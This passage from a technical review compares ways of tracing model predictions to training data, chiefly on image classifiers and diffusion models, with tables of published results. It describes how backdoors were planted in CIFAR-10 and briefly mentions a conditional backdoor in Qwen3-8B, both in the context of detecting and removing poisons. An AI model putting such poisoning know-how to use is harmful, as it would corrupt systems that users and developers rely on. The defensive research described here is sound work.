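The evidence for tracing by similarity is better when the attack is a backdoor. In *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026) planted a backdoor in CIFAR-10 by adding a small black-and-white pattern to the corner of 500 training pictures, 1% of the total. They used 50 pictures from each of the ten classes, gave each class its own pattern, and labelled each picture as the next class in the list. The backdoor worked almost every time.

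The researchers then ranked the training pictures for each of 100 test pictures with triggers. The correct matches for each test picture were the 50 poisoned samples made from pictures of the same class, so recall and precision in the top 50 are equal.

The baselines included plain feature similarity (cosine similarity between penultimate-layer vectors), the dot product of gradients, TRAK, and an efficient version of influence functions. The last three methods in the table are the researchers' own.

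| Method | Recall in the first 50 | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 0.011 | 0.045 |
| Dot product of gradients | 0.010 | 0.217 |
| TRAK | 0.009 | 0.189 |
| Influence functions | 0.058 | 0.504 |
| Feature similarity | 0.985 | 1.000 |
| Information loss | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Information gain | 0.974 | 0.998 |
| Information gain, faster version | 0.974 | 0.998 |

Feature similarity missed fewer than one in 50 poisoned pictures on average, and it always ranked a poisoned picture first. The best new method improved on this by less than one picture per query.

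That method, information loss, measures how much more uncertain the model would be about the query without a set of training samples S. The researchers can't read this uncertainty directly from a trained network, so they replace the network with a simpler statistical model that behaves similarly near the trained parameters. The score is

½ ln(v(without S) / v(all data))

where v is the variance of the simpler model's prediction for the query. If removing S raised the variance from 0.2 to 0.8, the score would be ½ ln 4, or 0.69. The method builds up its list one sample at a time, each time adding the sample whose removal raises the variance most. It compares samples by the gradients of the model's output, but it doesn't use the labels.

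This may explain why the other gradient methods did badly. They use the gradient of the loss, which shrinks towards zero once the model has learned to give a poison its wrong label. Feature similarity and information loss don't have this shrinking factor. Tailor and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and the choice of output may have mattered too. All the methods also used only the finished model, although some gradient methods work better with copies saved during training.

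The task was probably easier than tracing a backdoor in practice. Random selection scored 0.011, but a random choice from all 50,000 pictures would score 0.001, so the search seems to have covered only a single class of about 5,000 pictures, 50 of them poisons. There were also no harmless pictures with the same trigger, so a method that recognised the pattern in the corner would have found all the poisons. Feature similarity did much worse on the conditional backdoor in Qwen3-8B, where the training data included harmless samples with the trigger.

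### Removing an attack without finding every poison

A trace can have low precision and low recall and still lead to a successful repair. In *Δ-Influence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) start from a single misclassified picture, as a traceback does, but they aim to remove the attack by retraining. Ordinary influence functions flagged too many clean pictures, so they looked at how the scores change when the query changes.

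Let I(i, q) be the influence of training sample i on the query q, where a high value means that the sample supports the wrong answer. The method alters the query in several ways, each time giving it a random label and also blurring it, rotating it or changing its colours. For the j-th alteration g_j, it computes

Δ(i, j) = I(i, g_j(q)) − I(i, q)

A poisoned sample's influence depends on the link between this kind of picture and the attacker's label, so every alteration that breaks the link should sharply reduce the influence. A clean sample may also lose influence under some alterations, but rarely under all of them. The method flags a sample if Δ falls below a threshold for nearly all the alterations.

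Suppose the threshold is −5 and the method uses three alterations. A poisoned sample scores 8 on the original query and 1, −1 and 2 on the altered ones. The changes are −7, −9 and −6, all below the threshold, so the method flags it. A clean sample scores 6 on the original query and 0, 5 and −1 on the altered ones. The changes are −6, −1 and −7, and the method doesn't flag it because the second drop is too small.

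The researchers tested this on three attacks: Witches' Brew, a patch in the corner of the picture, and a faint pattern over the whole picture.

| Dataset and attack | Poison in the data | Precision | Recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, faint pattern | 1% | 13.3% | 100% | 0.96 |
| CIFAR-10, patch | 1% | 17.6% | 99.1% | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-10, Witches' Brew | 1% | 3.3% | 19.4% | 0.38 |
| CIFAR-100, faint pattern | 0.25% | 2.9% | 100% | 0.96 |
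| CIFAR-100, patch | 0.7% | 37.3% | 96.9% | 0.82 |
| CIFAR-100, Witches' Brew | 0.25% | 2.1% | 62.4% | 0.75 |

In every row of the table, most of the flagged pictures were not poisoned. But after the researchers deleted all the flagged pictures and retrained the model, the attack success rate was below 5% in all six cases. With the closest competing methods, it was below 5% in three.

In the extreme case, the Witches' Brew attack on CIFAR-10, the trace found only about 97 of the 500 poisons, and its AUROC of 0.38 was worse than guessing. Yet retraining without the flagged pictures cut attack success to 0%. When the researchers instead removed the other 80.6% of the poisons and kept the ones the trace had found, the attack still worked every time. The poisons the trace had found, about a fifth of the total, were therefore enough to cause the error.

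The two deletions weren't perfectly matched, because the first, at 3.3% precision, must have removed some 2,800 clean pictures along with the 97 poisons, while the second removed only poisons. Losing the clean pictures may have helped to stop the attack. It also lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, since the retrained model scored 91.0% after the first deletion and 92.2% after the second.

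Li and colleagues found that removing only some of the poisons disabled the patch backdoor, whereas the faint pattern kept working until nearly all of them were removed. A recall of 90% might therefore be enough to disable one attack but not another.

Shan and colleagues reported 99.7% precision and 96.8% recall for Witches' Brew on CIFAR-10 with the same share of poison, far higher than 3.3% and 19.4%. It isn't clear how much of the gap comes from the methods, because the two groups used different networks and different versions of the attack, and Li and colleagues didn't include the earlier system in their comparison.

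Accuracy also depends on which sample the trace starts from. When Li and colleagues started from a known poison in the training set instead of the misclassified picture, recall for Witches' Brew on CIFAR-10 fell to 8.4%, and the attack still worked every time after retraining. On CIFAR-100, the same change raised recall to 84.0%, and the attack no longer worked. Searching for samples similar to a known poison therefore may not repair the model.

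Tracing from several misclassified pictures, or queries, improves precision, at least with backdoors, which can cause many errors of the same kind. On Imagenette, a small ten-class subset of ImageNet, the researchers poisoned 10% of the pictures with a patch. A trace from one query had 49.0% precision and 100% recall. Combining the traces from five queries raised precision to 66.7% and kept recall at 100%, but going from five to ten added only half a percentage point of precision. For the faint pattern, precision rose only from 25.8% with one query to 28.7% with ten.

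## How accurately can an ordinary prediction be traced?

When a classifier labels an ordinary photograph of an aeroplane, nobody has planted training samples to produce that label, so there is no list of responsible samples to check a trace against. Instead, a trace counts as accurate if it predicts what happens when a developer removes or relabels training samples and retrains the model. *Datamodels* in 2022 and the TRAK paper in 2023 both found that feature similarity predicts this badly. In November 2023, Singla and colleagues found that it predicts this well, with a fraction of the computation needed by the methods that had beaten it. Most of the disagreement arises because the researchers tested different kinds of similarity search and scored them on different tests.

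### Measuring influence with 300,000 models

The researchers behind *Datamodels* estimated influence by brute force. They trained 300,000 small networks, each on a different random half of CIFAR-10. For each network they recorded f, the lead of the query's correct class over its closest rival. They then gave every training sample i a weight θᵢ, choosing the weights that minimise

(1/m) Σⱼ (g(Sⱼ) − f(Sⱼ))² + λ Σᵢ |θᵢ|

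Here m is the number of networks, Sⱼ is the half of the data that network j trained on, and g(Sⱼ) is the sum of the weights of the samples in that half. An aeroplane gets a positive weight if the lead tends to be larger when it is in the training set. The λ term pushes most weights to exactly zero, on the assumption that any one prediction depends on few samples. The same networks can be used for every query, but training them at about 17 seconds each would take two months on one GPU.

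To find the samples that a prediction depends on, the researchers deleted those with the largest positive weights and retrained. A test image "flips" if the retrained networks get it wrong on average. About half of 300 CIFAR-10 test images flipped with 250 deletions or fewer, which is 0.5% of the training set, and 20% flipped with fewer than 40. The researchers also tried deleting the samples nearest to the query, measured by Euclidean distance between a trained classifier's feature vectors. That search, influence functions and TracIn all did much worse, and the best of the three needed more than 600 deletions per image to flip 20%.

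The samples with large weights did look like the query, though. Those with positive weights tended to be from the same class as the query, and those with negative weights were from other classes. So resemblance is clearly related to influence, but the plain distance search wasn't finding the similar pictures that had the most influence.

### TRAK and its similarity baseline

TRAK, from Park and colleagues, aims for similar accuracy with far fewer models. It replaces the trained network with a linear model that behaves almost identically for small changes to the parameters. In this linear model, a sample's features are its gradient, the list of numbers showing how the network's output for that sample would respond to a small change in each parameter. A random projection shortens the list from millions of entries to about 20,000. With one network, the score of training sample i for query q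 is

g(q)ᵀ (GᵀG)⁻¹ g(xᵢ) · (1 − pᵢ)

where g is the shortened gradient, G is the table of shortened gradients for the whole training set, and pᵢ is the probability the network gives to sample i's own label. As in the representer formula, samples that the model fits badly count for more. TRAK then averages over several networks, each trained on a random part of the data, and sets small scores to zero.

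The matrix in the middle discounts directions that many training samples share. Suppose GᵀG has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the query's gradient is (1, 1). A plain dot product gives samples with gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1) the same score of 1. With the matrix, the first scores 0.01 and the second still scores 1, because hardly any other training sample has a gradient in that direction. On a version of CIFAR-10 with only cats and dogs, leaving out this matrix cut TRAK's linear datamodeling score (LDS) from 0.499 to 0.056.

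On the full CIFAR-10, TRAK with 20 networks had an LDS of 0.271, compared with 0.199 for datamodels with 5,000 networks, 0.056 for TracIn and 0.037 for influence functions.

Park and colleagues also tested a similarity baseline, which took the dot product of penultimate-layer features and made it negative if the labels differed. They concluded that such methods are "unable to make meaningful counterfactual predictions". They plot the baseline's results without exact figures, but give figures for a related experiment. When they ran TRAK with 100 networks on penultimate-layer features instead of gradients, the LDS on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.413 to 0.120. That version still includes the matrix and the averaging, so it is more than a plain similarity search.

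Park and colleagues also tested how well similarity traces a prediction, by removing training pairs and retraining a model that matches photographs with captions. When they removed the 400 pairs that TRAK ranked highest for a given photograph and caption, less than 0.5% of the data, the model's similarity score for that photograph and caption fell by 0.36 on average. Removing the 400 nearest neighbours in the model's own feature space instead lowered the score by 0.11, less than a third as much.

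### The search that did well

Singla and colleagues changed three parts of the similarity search: the encoder, the samples it searches, and the measure of distance.

Their encoder is a network trained with MoCo, a method that uses no labels. The network receives two randomly cropped and recoloured versions of the same picture and learns to give them feature vectors that are similar to each other but different from those of other pictures. For CIFAR-10, the researchers trained a ResNet-18 this way on the dataset's own pictures. For ImageNet, they downloaded a pretrained MoCo network. Both encoders were trained without the classifier whose predictions the researchers wanted to trace.

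The search then covers only training samples from the query's true class. This works for a correct prediction, which is mainly what these experiments examine. Someone tracing a mistake would have to decide whether to search the true class, the class the model predicted, or both, and Singla and colleagues didn't test this choice.

The last step ranks those samples with an exemplar SVM. A support vector machine, or SVM, separates two groups of points with the flat boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. In an exemplar SVM, one of the groups is a single point. Here that point is the query, and the other group is every training sample in its class, so 5,000 pictures on CIFAR-10. The boundary gives each training sample a score

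w · φ(x) + b

and the samples with the highest scores, which come closest to the query's side, are the top suspects.

To see how this differs from ordinary distance, suppose the first feature of an aeroplane picture is the amount of sky and the second is how visible the propellers are. The query is at (3, 3), and the class contains three training pictures.

| | Features | Euclidean distance to the query | Exemplar-SVM score |
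|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1) | 2.00 | −1.67 |
| B | (6, 1.5) | 3.35 | −1.00 |
| C | (0, 1.5) | 3.35 | −1.00 |

A is the nearest neighbour because it has the same amount of sky as the query. But the amount of sky varies widely within the class, and the query's is typical. The query's propellers set it apart. The widest gap between the query and the other three points is vertical, so the SVM gives the sky no weight and ranks B and C above A. TRAK's matrix similarly discounts what many samples have in common. This may be partly why both methods beat plain similarity, although neither paper makes the comparison.

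### What happened after retraining

Singla and colleagues tested the search on 100 CIFAR-10 test images. They deleted up to 1,280 training samples per image and retrained a small network, ResNet-9.

| Method | Networks trained for the ranking | Flipped with under 500 deletions | Flipped with up to 1,280 deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo features and exemplar SVM | 1 | 23% | 55% |
| TRAK | 20 | 16% | 28% |
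| Datamodels | 10,000 | 23% | 31% |

Relabelling gave even better results. Relabelling fewer than 30 samples flipped the predictions for 47% of the images, compared with 20% for TRAK with 100 networks and 50% for datamodels with all 300,000 networks.

With 100 images, a result of 55% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. The lead over TRAK with 20 networks is too large to be chance, but the sample is too small to distinguish 47% from 50%.

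The deletion figures may also partly reflect how many samples were removed from the query's class, rather than which ones. The search gained most of its lead between 500 and 1,280 deletions, by which point it had removed a quarter of that class. The rivals may have deleted some samples from other classes. Datamodels give most samples a weight of exactly zero, so once the positive weights run out, the order of the rest is arbitrary and the next deletions may come from any class. Singla and colleagues don't report a test with random deletions from the query's class, so we can't tell how much of the 55% comes simply from shrinking that class.

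The relabelling result doesn't have this problem, because 30 pictures are far too few to noticeably shrink a class of 5,000. This result is the best evidence that the search finds samples that matter.

Deletion is a harder test for look-alikes, because deleting one near-copy of the query may not change the prediction if others remain. *Integrated Influence* (Yang, Gu and Sun, 2025) illustrates this with a curve fitted to a handful of points. Deleting the training point beside the query does not move the curve, because two other nearby points keep the fit the same. The three points together determine the prediction, although the deleted point seems to have no influence when tested alone.

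### The test on ImageNet

Singla and colleagues tested 30 images on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training pictures in 1,000 classes. Deleting fewer than 16 training pictures flipped the prediction for four of the images, and deleting fewer than 130, about a tenth of a typical class, flipped it for 16. TRAK needed far more deletions.

This is impressive for a search that anybody can run with a downloaded encoder. But 16 out of 30 is compatible with a true rate of about 36% to 70%, and 4 out of 30 with a rate of about 5% to 30%.

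The networks were also only 67% accurate, and the researchers retrained just one at each step of their search for the smallest sufficient deletion. They left out images that four ordinary networks got wrong on average, but the networks may have only narrowly classified some of the remaining 30 correctly. If a network gets an image wrong a fifth of the time even without any deletion, the chance of at least one such error over six retrainings is 1 − 0.8⁶, or 74%. Each error makes the required deletion look smaller than it is, so the absolute numbers may be too optimistic. The comparison with TRAK is more reliable, since TRAK's results came from the same procedure.

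However, this test used a weak version of TRAK, with at most four networks and gradients shortened to 4,096 numbers. For their own ImageNet results, Park and colleagues used 100 networks and gradients of 15,000 numbers, and reached an LDS of 0.188. Singla and colleagues explain that the gradients for four networks already took up 160 GB, more than the dataset itself. The experiment therefore shows that similarity search beats TRAK when storage is tight, but not which method would do better if both had ample resources.

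### Why the papers disagree

The table shows how differently the three papers set up their similarity searches.

| | *Datamodels* | Park and colleagues | Singla and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | A classifier trained with labels | The classifiers under study | MoCo, trained without labels |
| Samples searched | No restriction to one class mentioned | All classes, with a minus sign if labels differ | The query's class |
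| Comparison | Euclidean distance | Dot product | Exemplar SVM |
| Main test | Deletion | LDS | Deletion and relabelling |

Singla and colleagues varied these choices on CIFAR-10. Searching with MoCo features found smaller sets of training images whose removal changed the prediction than searching with features from the same kind of network trained with labels. The exemplar SVM worked better than Euclidean distance for every encoder they tried, and searching only the query's class worked better than searching all classes. A similarity search like the one in *Datamodels* uses the less accurate option in all three cases.

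Park and colleagues tried cosine similarity as well as the dot product, and it made little difference to their poor result. The dot product therefore probably doesn't explain that result, even though it did very badly in the tests by Hanawa and colleagues.

Training the encoder without labels usually helped. Two other label-free methods, BYOL and SimCLR, also beat features trained with labels, but DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, did not when the researchers trained it on CIFAR-10. A public DINO network and a newer MoCo network, both trained on the much larger ImageNet, did very well, so the encoder's training data may matter as much as the training method.

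Matching human judgements of similarity more closely didn't help either. DreamSim, an encoder fine-tuned on people's judgements of which pictures look alike, agrees with people about 96% of the time, but it was no better than MoCo at choosing samples to delete.

The researchers compared the MoCo search with the cosine similarity of gradients, the method that had done best in the tests by Hanawa and colleagues. Gradient similarity found more images whose predictions flip with fewer than 200 deletions, although MoCo was ahead for larger deletions. An investigator who wants a short list of suspect training samples might therefore do better with gradients, provided the model is available.

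The choice of test explains much of the remaining difference between the papers' results. On the LDS, Singla and colleagues' own similarity scores were as weak as the earlier papers suggested they would be.

| Method | Networks | LDS on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Datamodels | 300,000 | 0.56 |
| Datamodels | 50,000 | 0.43 |
| Datamodels | 10,000 | 0.24 |
| TRAK | 100 | 0.22 |
| TRAK | 20 | 0.15 |
| TRAK | 5 | 0.08 |
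| Similarity | 1 | 0.08 |

Datamodels with 10,000 networks scored three times as high as similarity on the LDS, yet flipped far fewer images with up to 1,280 deletions. The results can differ because choosing samples to delete only requires ranking them well, whereas the LDS adds up the scores, so their sizes matter too.

Suppose samples A, B and C truly raise the lead of the correct class by 10, 2 and 1, and a similarity search scores them 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8. The search ranks them correctly, but its scores don't show that A matters five times as much as B. Adding the scores would predict that B and C together (1.7) help more than A alone (1.0), when B and C actually raise the lead by 3 and A raises it by 10.

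The comparison also puts the similarity method at a slight disadvantage. For the LDS, the researchers replaced the exemplar SVM with scores based on inverse distance, so the 0.08 is not a score for the search that did well on deletion. Datamodels have an advantage because they learn to predict exactly what the LDS measures.

TRAK with 20 networks also scored differently in the two papers, 0.15 in Singla and colleagues' test and 0.271 in Park and colleagues' own. Park and colleagues averaged five networks trained on each subset to reduce training noise, while Singla and colleagues don't report how many they used. Under Vary and colleagues' noise formula, a method that scores 0.271 with five networks per subset would score about 0.17 with one, so a noisier test could account for most of the gap.

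### What the extra models still buy

Datamodels with all 300,000 networks still did clearly better on deletion. The similarity search found a deletion as small as theirs for only 14 of the 100 images. *Datamodels* reports that deleting 250 or fewer training samples flips the prediction for about half of test images, whereas the similarity search flipped 23% with nearly 500 deletions. The two papers used different images and somewhat different procedures, but those differences alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

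A good similarity search misses many of the samples that a prediction depends on most. The pictures that datamodels rank highest are more varied than the ones nearest in MoCo's feature space, which suggests that some of the missed samples don't look much like the query. Singla and colleagues acknowledge that other factors must contribute.

Part of datamodels' advantage is specific to the kind of network they were computed for. The researchers tested this by using rankings computed for ResNet-9 to choose which training samples to delete for MobileNetV2, which has a different design. TRAK and datamodels both got worse. The similarity search, which never used ResNet-9, now beat TRAK with 100 networks and datamodels with 50,000. Datamodels with 300,000 networks still performed best, so much of what they had measured must hold for both designs.

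Similarity search is attractive to someone who has the training data but not the model, or who expects the model to change. But it can't explain why two networks trained on the same pictures make different predictions.

### The comparison since 2023

Work from 2025 and 2026 hasn't settled the matter, because researchers have mostly compared gradient-based methods with one another.

Yang and colleagues' method, for example, is meant to credit groups of samples that support a prediction together, which deleting samples one at a time can't do. It first adjusts the model until it does badly on the query, and uses the adjusted model's predictions as artificial labels for the training samples. It then moves these labels back to the real ones in small steps, and adds up how much each sample's change of label affects the query along the way.

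On 5,000 handwritten digits, this gave an LDS of 0.164, compared with 0.138 for TracIn, 0.112 for TRAK and 0.104 for influence functions. The experiments are small and don't include a similarity search. TRAK ranked below TracIn here but above it in Park and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, so the order of these methods can change with the dataset and the set-up.

Tailor and colleagues included plain feature similarity in 2026, and it nearly matched their best method, but they were tracing a backdoor. For ordinary predictions, the strongest evidence for similarity search is still the 2023 experiment with 100 small pictures and 30 larger ones. A fairer comparison would run TRAK with its full number of networks on ImageNet, use several hundred queries, and include random deletions from the query's class.

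## Does tracing by similarity work for image generators and language models?

Tracing by similarity works in part for image generators. Deleting the training pictures that most resemble a generated picture changes the retrained generator's output more than deleting random pictures does, but usually less than deleting the pictures that slower methods select. For language models, accuracy depends heavily on what else is in the training data. In one test, tracing by similarity found nearly every harmful sample, but it did much worse once the researchers added harmless samples on the same subjects.

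### No class to search

When a classifier labels an aeroplane as a frog, the investigator can limit the search to training pictures labelled "frog". A generated charcoal drawing of a bird has no such label, so the investigator has to search the whole training set. Which kind of similarity to look for is also unclear. One encoder may return photographs of birds and another charcoal drawings of fruit, and both kinds of picture may have contributed to the output.

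The same problem is more awkward in text, because two training samples can share a subject, a format and most of their words but train the model to behave in opposite ways. For example, one sample may contain an answer to a harmful request and the other a refusal.

The image generators in these experiments are diffusion models. During training, the algorithm adds random noise to a picture, and the network learns to predict that noise. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, usually guided by a text prompt. The loss on a picture is the error in the noise prediction. Researchers can compute this loss for any picture, including a generated one, to check whether a retrained model still represents that picture well.

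### Generators tuned on known pictures

Retraining a large generator takes a lot of compute, so Wang, Efros and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, made pictures whose source they already knew. They fine-tuned more than 18,000 copies of Stable Diffusion, a public text-to-image generator, each on a single photograph of an object or a small set of pictures in one style. Each copy then generated the object in new settings, or new subjects in that style. They tested whether tracing could find the pictures used for fine-tuning, called exemplars, among a million random pictures from LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images.

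The table gives recall at 10 for the exemplars. A random search would score about 0.00001.

| Encoder | Objects | Styles |
|---|---|---|
| DINO, trained on pictures alone | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| CLIP, trained to match pictures with captions | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Stable Diffusion's own features | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| DINO, tuned on exemplars | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| CLIP, tuned on exemplars | 0.46 | 0.28 |

DINO ranked the right photograph in the first ten, among a million others, more than half the time. Styles were much harder to trace. Part of the gap is due to the scoring, because one of the two style collections had about 12 exemplars per artist, and ten results can't include them all. But even an encoder built to describe artistic style did no better than DINO or CLIP.

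Tracing an object to its source was also less accurate when the prompt changed the medium. For object classes kept out of the tuning, DINO's recall was 0.85 when the prompt described an ordinary scene and 0.57 when it asked for a watercolour, a tattoo or some other medium. CLIP's recall fell from 0.64 to 0.29.

To tune an encoder, the researchers added one linear layer and trained it to give an exemplar and the pictures generated from it similar vectors. This raised recall, but one of their control experiments suggests that the tuned encoders had mostly learned to match real pictures with generated ones of the same thing. For this control, they captioned real pictures automatically, generated new pictures from the captions with ordinary Stable Diffusion, and tuned the encoders on these pairs instead. They had not fine-tuned the generator on the real pictures, so those pictures had no special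 influence on the generated ones. In this smaller experiment, tuning on true exemplars raised CLIP's recall from 0.271 to 0.363, and tuning on the control pairs raised it to 0.359. For DINO, the control pairs gave a little over half of the gain.

Wang and colleagues also turn similarities into percentages of influence, which would be convenient for paying royalties. They subtract the highest similarity from each one, divide by a constant τ, exponentiate, subtract a second constant λ, set negative results to zero and rescale the rest to add up to 100%. With τ = 0.05 and λ = 0.1, similarities of 0.80, 0.75 and 0.50 become 77%, 23% and 0%. The constants come from the exemplar data, where the pictures used for tuning share all the credit by definition. The percentages therefore estimate which picture was the exemplar, and it is hard to justify reading them as how much each picture contributed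 to the output.

Fine-tuning also gives an exemplar far more weight than a picture has in ordinary training. When the researchers fine-tuned generators on 1,000 unrelated pictures instead of a few related ones, an encoder's score on the exemplar test predicted less accurately how well the encoder would find those pictures.

### Making the generator forget

A year later, much of the same team tested attribution by retraining from scratch, which takes more computation. In *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images*, Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2024) used MS-COCO, a collection of about 100,000 captioned photographs. They deleted the pictures a method ranked highest for one generated picture, trained a new generator on the rest, and measured how much higher its loss on the generated picture was than the original generator's. They also used the new generator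 to make a picture from the same noise and compared it with the original. Diffusion models trained separately on the same data produce nearly the same picture from the same noise, so a large change suggests that the deleted pictures mattered.

They proposed a new way to choose those pictures, too. One could make the generator forget each training picture in turn and check whether it can still produce the query, but that would take 100,000 rounds of forgetting. They reverse the procedure. The generator forgets the query, and they check which training pictures it now represents worse. If L(x; θ) is the loss on picture x with parameters θ, and N is the number of training pictures, the method changes the parameters to

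θ′ = θ + (α/N) F⁻¹ ∇L(q; θ)

and gives training picture xᵢ the score

L(xᵢ; θ′) − L(xᵢ; θ)

Here α sets the size of the step. F is the Fisher information matrix, which estimates how sensitive the model's performance on its training data is to each change in the parameters. Multiplying by its inverse limits changes that would make the model worse at generating unrelated pictures. Forgetting can take as little as one step, but the method must then compute the altered model's loss on every training picture, which takes 2.28 hours per query for MS-COCO.

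### An embedding trained for attribution

Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2025) then trained a nearest-neighbour search to imitate those slow-to-compute scores, in *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*. They generated 5,000 pictures, found the 10,000 training pictures nearest to each in DINO's feature space, and scored these with an improved version of the unlearning method. At the stated speed, computing all 50 million scores would take more than 1,000 hours on one GPU.

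They then trained a small network that turns DINO's features of a picture and CLIP's features of its caption into a new vector, or embedding. They trained it so that the cosine similarity between the embeddings of a query and a training picture predicts how highly the unlearning method would rank that picture for that query. After training, tracing is an ordinary nearest-neighbour search.

The table shows how the loss on the generated picture changed, in thousandths, after 500 or 4,000 training pictures were deleted and the model was retrained. The figures are averages over 110 generated pictures.

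| Method | Time per query | Storage | Rise in loss, 500 deleted | Rise in loss, 4,000 deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | – | – | 3.51 | 3.47 |
| CLIP, pictures only | 10 ms | 0.2 GB | 4.18 | 6.44 |
| DINOv2 | 28 ms | 0.5 GB | 3.89 | 6.26 |
| DINO | 12 ms | 0.4 GB | 4.76 | 8.06 |
| DINO, tuned on exemplars | 12 ms | 0.4 GB | 4.75 | 8.11 |
| Embedding trained on unlearning scores | 19 ms | 0.4 GB | 5.28 | 9.35 |
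| TRAK | 3.8 min | 290 GB | 5.18 | 7.05 |
| D-TRAK, TRAK adapted to diffusion models | 47 s | 30 GB | 5.44 | 9.59 |
| Improved unlearning | 2.28 h | 1.9 GB | 5.83 | 10.70 |

With 4,000 deletions, plain DINO achieved 63% of the unlearning method's advantage over random selection, and the trained embedding achieved 81%. The embedding was also about 2,500 times faster than D-TRAK and more than 400,000 times faster than unlearning. Generating one picture takes 21.5 seconds on the same hardware, so an embedding search adds almost nothing to the total time, while the unlearning method multiplies it several hundred times.

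Tuning DINO on exemplars made no difference here, which is consistent with the 2023 control experiment. DINOv2 was among the weakest encoders, although it found wrong labels on CIFAR-10 very well. An encoder that classifies images well may be poor at identifying which training images influenced a generated one.

The trained embedding's advantage is less clear in the pictures themselves. After 4,000 deletions, the mean squared difference between the original and regenerated pictures was 0.063 for the trained embedding and 0.059 for plain DINO, with standard errors of about 0.002. Random deletion gave 0.041 and unlearning gave 0.075.

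The embedding's training also makes it likely to miss influential pictures that are not among DINO's nearest neighbours. Only those neighbours received unlearning scores. In a tenth of the training steps, the researchers drew a random picture from outside that group and assigned it the worst possible rank. This improved the overall ranking, because most such pictures really are irrelevant. But it also trained the embedding to treat pictures outside the group as having no influence, an assumption that a tracer would want to check.

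The researchers could not feasibly retrain Stable Diffusion, so they measured only how well the embedding reproduced the unlearning method's ranking of 100,000 candidates. Embeddings without caption features did much worse, whereas on MS-COCO tuned picture features had beaten tuned caption features. Captions may matter more in the larger model, or the unlearning method may overrate similar captions when applied to it. Agreement with that method can't show which explanation is right. The embedding also learned only the ranking of the training pictures, so it doesn't show how much more the first one mattered than the hundredth.

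### Matching patches

Ready-made encoders reduce a whole picture to one vector, but a generator may take an ear from one training picture and a background from another. *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (Zhao, Du and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares small square patches, without using the generator.

Their method comes from the mathematics of diffusion. For a finite training set, there is an exact formula for the best possible noise prediction. It is an average over the training pictures, in which a picture counts for more the closer it lies to the noisy input. A network that followed the formula perfectly could only reproduce its training pictures. Real networks do generate new ones, and a recent theory explains part of this by applying the same formula to patches. The weight of a training patch u for a noisy patch x is

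exp(−‖x − √ᾱ u‖² / 2(1 − ᾱ))

divided by the sum of the same expression over all training patches. The number ᾱ falls from 1 to 0 as the noise increases. At ᾱ = 0.5, three patches with squared distances of 1, 2 and 6 would get weights of 73%, 27% and 0.5%. A training picture's score is the sum of the weights of its best-matching patches, over all positions in the generated picture and several noise levels.

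The researchers tested this with the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which measures how well a method predicts the effect of training on random halves of the data. These are the results for generated pictures on CIFAR-2, a 5,000-picture subset of CIFAR-10, and CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs.

| Method | CIFAR-2 | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, cosine similarity | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
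| Raw pixels, cosine similarity | 0.054 | 0.026 | 0.044 |
| TRAK | 0.058 | 0.022 | 0.070 |
| Patches | 0.159 | 0.074 | 0.139 |
| D-TRAK | 0.188 | 0.111 | 0.168 |

Patch matching scored roughly four times as high as CLIP and came fairly close to D-TRAK, which needs the model's gradients. CLIP did no better than raw pixels. It was trained to match pictures with captions, and little in that training favours preserving the textures and local shapes that a small generator reuses.

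In a retraining test, the researchers deleted the 1,000 pictures that each method ranked highest, which is a fifth of the data for CIFAR-2. Deleting patch matching's picks changed the regenerated picture more than deleting D-TRAK's, with a median pixel distance of 8.43 against 7.68. Patch matching compares pixels, so it naturally does well on a pixel measure. By CLIP similarity, deleting D-TRAK's picks changed the picture very slightly more. The pictures were all at most 64 pixels across, and the best patch size varied with the noise level, so patch matching might need considerable adjustment for a modern generator.

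### The comparison of September 2026

Liu, Serrà and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution*, compared the main families of methods on three datasets, including ArtBench-10, a collection of artworks in ten styles. For each method, they deleted the 2% of training pictures ranked highest for each query, all at once, then retrained the generator and generated the queries again from the same noise. As a control, they trained a second generator after deleting the same number of pictures at random.

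They report an AUC, which here is the probability that a picture regenerated after the method's deletion resembles its original less than one regenerated after the random deletion. A score of 0.5 means the method was no better than chance. The table shows the average AUC over four measures of resemblance.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench-10 | MS-COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.613 | 0.590 | 0.704 |
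| DINO | 0.631 | 0.567 | 0.731 |
| D-TRAK, gradients | 0.671 | 0.720 | 0.711 |
| DAS, gradients | 0.762 | 0.804 | 0.733 |
| MUCS, unlearning | 0.870 | 0.850 | 0.738 |
| TID, gradients | 0.835 | 0.889 | 0.783 |
| TIDE, embedding trained on TID | 0.858 | 0.850 | 0.748 |

On CIFAR-10 and ArtBench-10, ready-made similarity was only a little better than chance. On MS-COCO it was about level with D-TRAK, DAS and MUCS, given standard errors of 0.02 to 0.03. The MS-COCO result also depends on how resemblance is measured. When Liu and colleagues measured it with CLIP, tracing with DINO (0.811) and CLIP (0.799) scored highest. When they used SSIM, which compares pixel structure, TID scored 0.773 and DINO 0.683. Deleting look-alikes may mainly change what a generated picture shows, while deleting the pictures that TID selects may also change its layout. CLIP's score is partly circular because the same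 encoder was used to choose the deletions and to measure their effect.

The two retraining studies also produced conflicting results on MS-COCO. D-TRAK was clearly ahead of DINO in the 2025 results but slightly behind it here. Liu and colleagues had to adapt D-TRAK to a different type of diffusion model, and they cite the DINOv2 paper for DINO, so neither method was quite the same in both studies.

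TID, their own method, estimates how much the generator's output at noisy versions of the query would change if a training picture were missing. It scores training picture xᵢ by the average, over several noise levels, of

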